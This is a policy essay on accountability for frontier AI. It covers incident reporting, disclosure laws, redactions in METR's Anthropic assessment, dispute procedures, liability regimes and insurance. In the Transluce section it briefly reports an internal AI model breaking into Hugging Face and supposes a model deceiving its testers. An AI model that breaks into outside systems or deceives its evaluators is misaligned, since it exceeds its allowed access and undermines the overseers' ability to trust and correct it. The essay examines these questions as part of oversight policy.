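AI companies would find this kind of sharing harder. In the 1980s most American power companies had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement in 2025 under which its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A confidential rating of each company's safeguards would be a much bigger step. Without a regulator that could act on a bad rating, companies might accept the embarrassment.

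*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a joint American and Chinese agreement, participants would see all of each other's AI research, could run any experiment the others could run, and could agree to ban work that looked dangerous. This would remove the secrecy that makes checking difficult. But it would be reckless without a working agreement to limit development, because every participant could immediately copy the best methods.

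### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and send urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the problem.

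Someone who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds out about it from another source. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Without this protection, a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude and harmed nobody would have good reason to keep quiet.

NASA has received about two million reports, so the protection evidently persuades people to write. The effect is clearer in Denmark, where reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 after the country gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001. This doesn't prove that flying became safer, and NASA's figures don't measure how often a mistake happens, because the reports are voluntary. But people need to hear about a hazard before they can fix it, and individual reports have led to corrections of confusing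 charts and procedures.

An AI version would need two changes. First, the receiving body might have to combine several incidents before it published a lesson. Airlines operate thousands of flights a day, which makes it easy to hide who sent a report, but there are only about ten frontier developers, and readers could often guess which one had the incident. Second, the protection should mainly cover individual employees, because a company that could escape a penalty by reporting would have less reason to prevent the incident.

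### Disclosure rules for AI

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the regulator sees much more than the public. By the time a model goes on sale, a developer that has signed the code normally sends the AI Office a report on how it assessed and reduced the systemic risks and why it decided to proceed. The report includes outside evaluators' findings where their contracts allow it. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and the developer can leave out commercially sensitive information. Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office, in some cases within two days.

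California's SB 53 relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state exempts incident reports from public records requests but will publish an anonymised summary of them each year from 2027.

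SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. That discourages the worst abuses, because an investigator might read the original later. But no official routinely compares the published version with the original, whereas the AI Office can begin its review with the full report.

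In Illinois, audit results will also be published once audits begin in 2028. Publication will be useful if the auditor explains its doubts. Readers would learn very little about the risk from a statement that the developer "substantially complied".

The confidential American framework for reviewing models before release is the least open of these arrangements. The government has a good reason to keep the questions in its hacking test secret, because developers could train their models on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the criteria for choosing models. Advocates who asked the president to release the framework could get most of what they need even if the test stayed secret.

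### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best available example of these problems. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

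METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used this power and to say whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers therefore learned how much progress had sped up but couldn't examine some of the evidence on whether the trend would continue.

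METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This strengthens the case for wider access, because ambiguous evidence needs second opinions, even if one trusted reader may be enough when the evidence is clear.

The redacted report was still worth publishing. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who compared the report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report.

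METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* had far fewer problems of this kind. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The November project went deeper into how Anthropic develops its models, which may explain the difference. If so, closer access will tend to produce findings that the public is less able to check.

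Developers can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used an unredacted report and covered the redactions planned for the public version. Anthropic's February report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to review, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers said they had not assessed whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. A rule that covers only redacted passages would therefore encourage developers to write vaguer reports. Developers should also have to list the important evidence they summarise or omit.

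### Parliament's request for the full report

In November, the business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

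The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something may not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, and committee members may struggle to interpret raw research data. As a compromise, technical staff from Britain's AI Security Institute could read the report at Anthropic's office and advise the committee on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would override a company's refusal, but Congress would still have to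 keep the information secret.

### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's right to redact is narrower for reports by METR's embedded staff than it was for the November assessment. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among the agreed categories for redaction. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. A broad reading of "model architectures" could still cover a lot of research, so the effect of the new terms won't be clear until future reports appear.

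OpenAI keeps more control in the six-week project, beginning in December, that Transluce describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether removals meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work, called "meta-transparency".

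Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because developers' most capable models are often unreleased, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, it couldn't tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone above the company's managers will see them.

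### Who should rule on a disputed redaction

At OpenAI, a dispute about a redaction goes first to the company's contact person. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the same board committee. The committee is more independent than the executives, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. METR can criticise Anthropic's redactions in public, though readers will struggle to judge a complaint about something they can't see.

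The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a better procedure. A company that wants to keep a trade secret out of the public record must submit a sworn statement explaining the harm that disclosure would cause, and the agency decides whether to withhold the information. Anyone who is refused a document can appeal and then go to a federal court, where a judge can read the document in private.

Organisations that hold secrets tend to withhold too much. Since 1996 a US interagency panel has heard appeals over classified documents, and in most of them it has released at least part of what an agency had withheld. People probably appeal the most doubtful decisions, so the typical decision may be better than this record suggests. Still, these appeals show that a second reader with full access often reaches a different decision.

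For AI, the regulator seems the best judge of disputed redactions if it has technical staff and a legal duty of confidentiality, as the AI Office does. A state evaluator that depends on developers for voluntary access would be a weaker choice. The developer should have to justify each redaction, and the assessor should be able to reply before the regulator rules. The disputed passage would stay secret until the ruling, because publication is irreversible. The regulator would therefore need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, so that a developer couldn't keep the passage secret by delaying.

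The ruling could also set a date when confidentiality ends. Attack instructions may stay dangerous for many years, but a training method that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in twelve months. Anthropic could then protect its lead now and still let other researchers check METR's evidence in late 2027.

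## Who answers when the risk model was wrong

An AI model may already have hurt people by the time other researchers can check its developer's evidence. The victims will want compensation, and the public will want to know who made the mistake. Whoever made it may owe the victims nothing, so a different party may have to pay them.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" for at least four things. A *duty to act* requires someone to do something before harm occurs, such as running a test or fixing a safeguard. A *duty to explain* requires them to justify what they did to someone entitled to ask, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee. *Legal liability* requires them to compensate the people they harmed. The *power to penalise* allows its holder to fine a company, withdraw its licence or prosecute it.

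A regulator may have to explain a bad decision to parliament without owing the victims any money. A company can pay a fine for a false report that hurt nobody, and even when there are victims, the fine usually goes to the state. California's SB 53 gives developers duties to act and to explain, and lets the Attorney General penalise them, but creates no new right to compensation.

### How responsibility gets lost

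Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of the serious flaws in risk models. If a developer, an auditor and a regulator all worked that carefully and made independent mistakes, fewer than 1% of flaws would get past all three:

0.2³ = 0.008

Now suppose each of them relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only 40%. Together they miss about 22%:

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

That is slightly worse than one careful reviewer working alone. It can be worse still if all three rely on the same test, because all three will miss any fault in it.

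When a risk model turns out to be wrong, each party has an excuse that may be true. The developer had outside approval, the auditor wasn't contracted to redo the tests, and the regulator relied on a qualified auditor. A regulator could prevent some of these excuses by naming, for each important figure in the risk model, one party that must check the figure against raw data and sign for it. The others could still check it, but the named party couldn't use their checks as a defence.

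### One failure and three parties

The developer that reported a 0.8% success rate for AI-assisted attacks on large companies had tested the AI model's hacking skills with a budget of 10 million tokens. Two of its engineers repeated the test with 100 million, saw the score keep rising, and warned their manager that the true rate might be 2%. The manager considered the result preliminary and left it out. The developer had promised in its published framework to test with the resources of a well-funded attacker, and it told the auditor and the regulator that its test showed the model's full ability.

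The auditor had promised to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. It confirmed that the test logs were genuine and accepted the test. It didn't know about the engineers' result, but it never asked about larger budgets, which it knew often raise scores.

The regulator had promised to review every filing and had 30 days to object. It read the auditor's favourable opinion and cleared the release without rerunning anything. Its own guidance recommended tests at several budgets, so its staff could have noticed that the report covered only one.

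Four months later, criminals use the AI model to shut down a hospital group's computers. The group loses $300 million, and two patients die after delays in their treatment.

Each party's liability depends on the type of law. Under *negligence*, a victim must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but in a product case usually has to show that the product was defective. A *statutory penalty* punishes a breach of a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt.

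| Party | Negligence | Strict liability | Statutory penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Pays if reporting the longer test would probably have prevented the attack | Pays if the law covers this kind of harm and the model contributed to it | Pays for the misleading claim and for breaking its own framework |
| Auditor | May owe its client, the developer; often owes the hospital group nothing | Usually owes nothing, because it didn't make or release the model | Pays only if the law sets penalties for careless audits |
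| Regulator | Usually immune | Owes nothing | Owes nothing, though its head may have to explain or resign |

The engineers' warning makes the negligence claim against the developer fairly strong. Without the warning, the developer would argue that other companies also stopped at 10 million tokens. That would help its defense, but a court could decide that the whole industry was careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios.

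Under negligence law, the developer would therefore be in a better legal position if nobody had run the longer test, so a cautious lawyer might discourage staff from looking for problems or writing them down. Strict liability largely removes that incentive, because the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone ran the test. A legal duty to run the longer test would also help.

Even with a strong negligence claim, the hospital group may not recover the whole $300 million. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the criminals, 40% to the developer and 10% to the group, which had ignored a software update. In some American states each party pays only its own share, so the group would collect $120 million from the developer and probably nothing from the criminals. In states where one wrongdoer may have to cover another's share, the developer could owe $270 million.

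### What happened to Boeing

Boeing's treatment after the two 737 MAX crashes is a precedent for dealing with a company that misled its regulator. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the FAA about the flight-control function MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain terms. The company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The families of the dead received $500 million and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*.

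Boeing's penalty was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated it had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects to escape it half the time still profits on average.

In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea agreement that December, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Under the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its conduct had broken the law. It owed another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million for the families, and had to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety. In return, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the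 2025 agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

The trial judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal. Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit denied their petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) and declined to rehear them in May 2026 (Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The only individual prosecutors charged, a former chief pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

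The civil cases were simpler. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and promised not to blame anyone else, and the families' lawyers agreed not to seek punitive damages from the company (Claims Journal (2021)). Most families settled privately. Juries decided the amount for a few others, awarding one family $49.5 million in May 2026 and another $29 million in August (CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026)). The first family also wants punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers. A court dismissed those claims, but the family's lawyers plan to appeal (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family* (2026)).

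The 20-month grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about forty times its two criminal penalties combined. For an AI developer, too, losing the right to sell a product is probably a stronger threat than a fine. Boeing was charged over what it told the FAA, not for misclassifying MCAS. A similar law could punish the developer in the hospital case for hiding the longer test, but it wouldn't punish a developer for an honest mistake.

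### Auditors and regulators in court

A client can sue its financial auditor over a careless audit, though the auditor's liability is limited. In 2018 a judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud that helped bring down Colonial Bank, and the firm later settled for $335 million. The federal agency that brought the claim had taken over the failed bank, and with it the client's right to sue.

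Outsiders have a harder time recovering damages from an auditor. New York's highest court ruled in 1931 that an auditor did not owe damages for negligence alone to a lender it hardly knew about, because otherwise a single mistake could expose it to unlimited claims from strangers. Some American courts have since relaxed this rule. Under federal securities law, investors usually have to prove that the auditor deceived them knowingly or recklessly, although the standard is tougher on auditors when a company sells new shares.

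The hospital group is in a similar position to that lender. A legislature could let the group sue the AI auditor, but a single $300 million claim would bankrupt most evaluators, and many would leave the field. Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence and lifts the cap for gross negligence. An AI law could do the same, which would keep careless auditors liable without making their work uninsurable.

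Regulators often owe no damages. The US government is immune from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the FAA after a fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people. The agency had checked only a sample of the manufacturer's work, and the court held that choosing how much to check was a matter of policy. The main reasons for immunity are that judges shouldn't take over such choices and that officials who fear lawsuits could refuse to approve anything.

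The same court limited this immunity in 1988, when it let a family sue over a polio vaccine because the government had allegedly licensed it without receiving test data that its own rules required. The regulator in the hospital case had only recommended tests at several budgets, so it would probably be immune. If a law had forbidden it to clear a release without those results, the victims might have a claim. The European Union can owe compensation for its institutions' mistakes, but only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals.

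### How nuclear operators pay

American nuclear law mostly avoids arguments about who was careless. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner must assume all liability for damage to the public. Its insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the operator or a pump manufacturer made the mistake. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, argues that this arrangement, called *channelling*, makes claims easier to process and settle. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. Victims still have to prove that the accident harmed them, but they don't have to find the error in the risk model.

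The money comes in two layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes. The owner must first buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. The total is the cap on the industry's liability:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion × 1.05 ≈ $16.3 billion

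The eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, listed the same basic amounts in August 2026. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress decides whether to provide money above the cap.

The government originally carried most of the risk. In 1957 private insurers offered $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the NRC, explains that the industry's own payments replaced that promise for large reactors by 1982, once enough of them were operating.

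The scheme's record is good, but it has never faced a catastrophe. The largest payout was about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and that some returned what they hadn't spent. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the scheme's limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

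Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The pooled layer also weakens the link between fault and payment. If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner about $26 million:

$2.5 billion / 95 ≈ $26 million

The owner that caused the accident would pay the same $26 million as every other owner, less than 1% of the damage. Its stronger reason to be careful is that it would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, far more than the public's claims. Sharing the bill gives the other owners a reason to watch each other, which they do through private inspections.

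### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of a frontier model would be liable even without proof of fault, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. The developer's total liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

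Trout argues that liability would be too weak without compulsory insurance, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The companies that move fastest may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk in advance. Because there are so few past accidents to learn from, insurers would themselves have to model how accidents could happen and inspect developers. Trout also expects insurers to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, and sees compulsory insurance as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement.

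The obvious objection is that a cap weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $15 million a year would halve the risk and save society $50 million:

| Limit on what the developer pays | Developer's yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $15 million to the developer? |
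| --- | --- | --- |
| A cap of $20 billion | $10 million | No |
| No cap, but the developer owns only $25 billion | $12.5 million | No |
| A cap of $80 billion, with compulsory insurance | $40 million, through a lower premium | Yes |

Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays, so a legal cap well above what the developer could pay, backed by insurance, is an improvement. The example supports this only if the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium. An insurer that relied on the developer's own risk model would set the wrong premium whenever the model was wrong. Trout also expects that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers little more careful, since they would mostly respond by reducing their activity.

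Raising $80 billion would be hard. If ten developers shared it as reactor owners do, each would owe $8 billion, about fifty times the charge per reactor. The government might have to back AI developers at first, as it did for nuclear power, and Trout expects it to cover risks that no private insurer will take.

The scheme would also have to define an accident. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of weapon or technical failure, and damage to critical infrastructure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A release of radiation is easy to trace to a plant, whereas the hospital group would first have to find out which AI model the criminals had used.

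Another drawback of exclusive liability is that victims could no longer sue the auditor, so a regulator would need other ways to punish careless audits, such as withdrawing a licence.

### Penalties and product liability for AI

American state laws on frontier AI contain nothing like this scheme. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California can fine up to $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first fine is therefore at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold.

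Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, so the hospital group couldn't sue under it. The group could probably still sue for negligence and use the developer's published framework as evidence. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has a good-faith exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. The company might therefore avoid a fine for its misleading claim if a manager sincerely thought the longer test was preliminary. The developer could also argue that an attack that killed two people and caused $300 million of damage is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

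Europe's new Product Liability Directive does more for some victims. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It may presume a defect if the company refuses, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company owes the same amount even if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

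The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property and data, so the families of the two patients might have a claim, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that a model that helps criminals is defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for business, which would exclude almost all of the hospital group's $300 million loss. A developer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would fail here because two engineers had discovered the problem. A separate EU proposal would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

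### Legal protection for audited developers

Some lawmakers have proposed protecting developers from liability if they take certain precautions. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, SB 3444, required the mildest precautions. According to PPC Land, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. No outsider would have had to check either document. A developer could have owed damages for a modest accident but not for a mass-casualty one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a weak approach to liability and unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a different bill, which included liability for some harm to children.

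California's SB 813 would have required more, because a developer would have needed a certificate from a private body. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the legal protection for certified developers in the March 2025 version as "civil immunity". By May the bill offered only a *rebuttable presumption* that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Both houses passed a much-revised bill on independent verification in August 2026.

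Immunity could end the hospital group's lawsuit as soon as the developer produced a certificate. Under a rebuttable presumption, the group could still win by showing that the developer had hidden the longer test, if the court let the group search the developer's records.

The best argument for legal protection is that it gives developers a reason to submit to audits the law doesn't require. It also makes the cost of a lawsuit more predictable, and a specialist certifier may judge a safeguard better than a jury would. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomes the idea but warns lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify developers' good faith.

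The main argument against protecting certified developers from liability is that it makes a certificate more valuable to the developer without making it more accurate. Developers would have a new reason to look for lenient certifiers, and victims would bear the losses from the certifiers' mistakes. Protection could also prevent lawsuits that would bring out internal documents an auditor may never have seen.

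Giving developers immunity for passing an audit therefore seems unwise while nobody knows how often auditors miss serious flaws. A narrower protection could work. A legislature could shield audited developers from punitive damages but still require them to compensate victims in full. A developer would lose this protection if it had withheld important evidence or chosen its own auditor.

### What insurers offer

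Insurers already sell some AI cover, mostly for ordinary commercial losses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered losses from errors by chatbots and other AI tools since 2025. Other insurers are reducing their cover. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have included optional exclusions for generative AI, so a company's general liability policy may no longer cover losses from the technology.

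Frontier developers need far more cover than most businesses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. The hospital attack alone would use up that amount. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one client, but one flaw in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of clients on the same day.

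An insurance quote could still help a regulator, because it reflects an outsider's estimate of the risk. If an insurer charges $3 million a year for a policy that pays $300 million after a serious attack and nothing otherwise, it presumably thinks the yearly chance of such an attack is below 1%. A developer that reports a chance of 1 in 10,000 but can't find anyone to insure it for less than $3 million should have to explain the difference. Part of the gap may come from the insurer's profit and allowance for uncertainty, but those would rarely account for a factor of 100.
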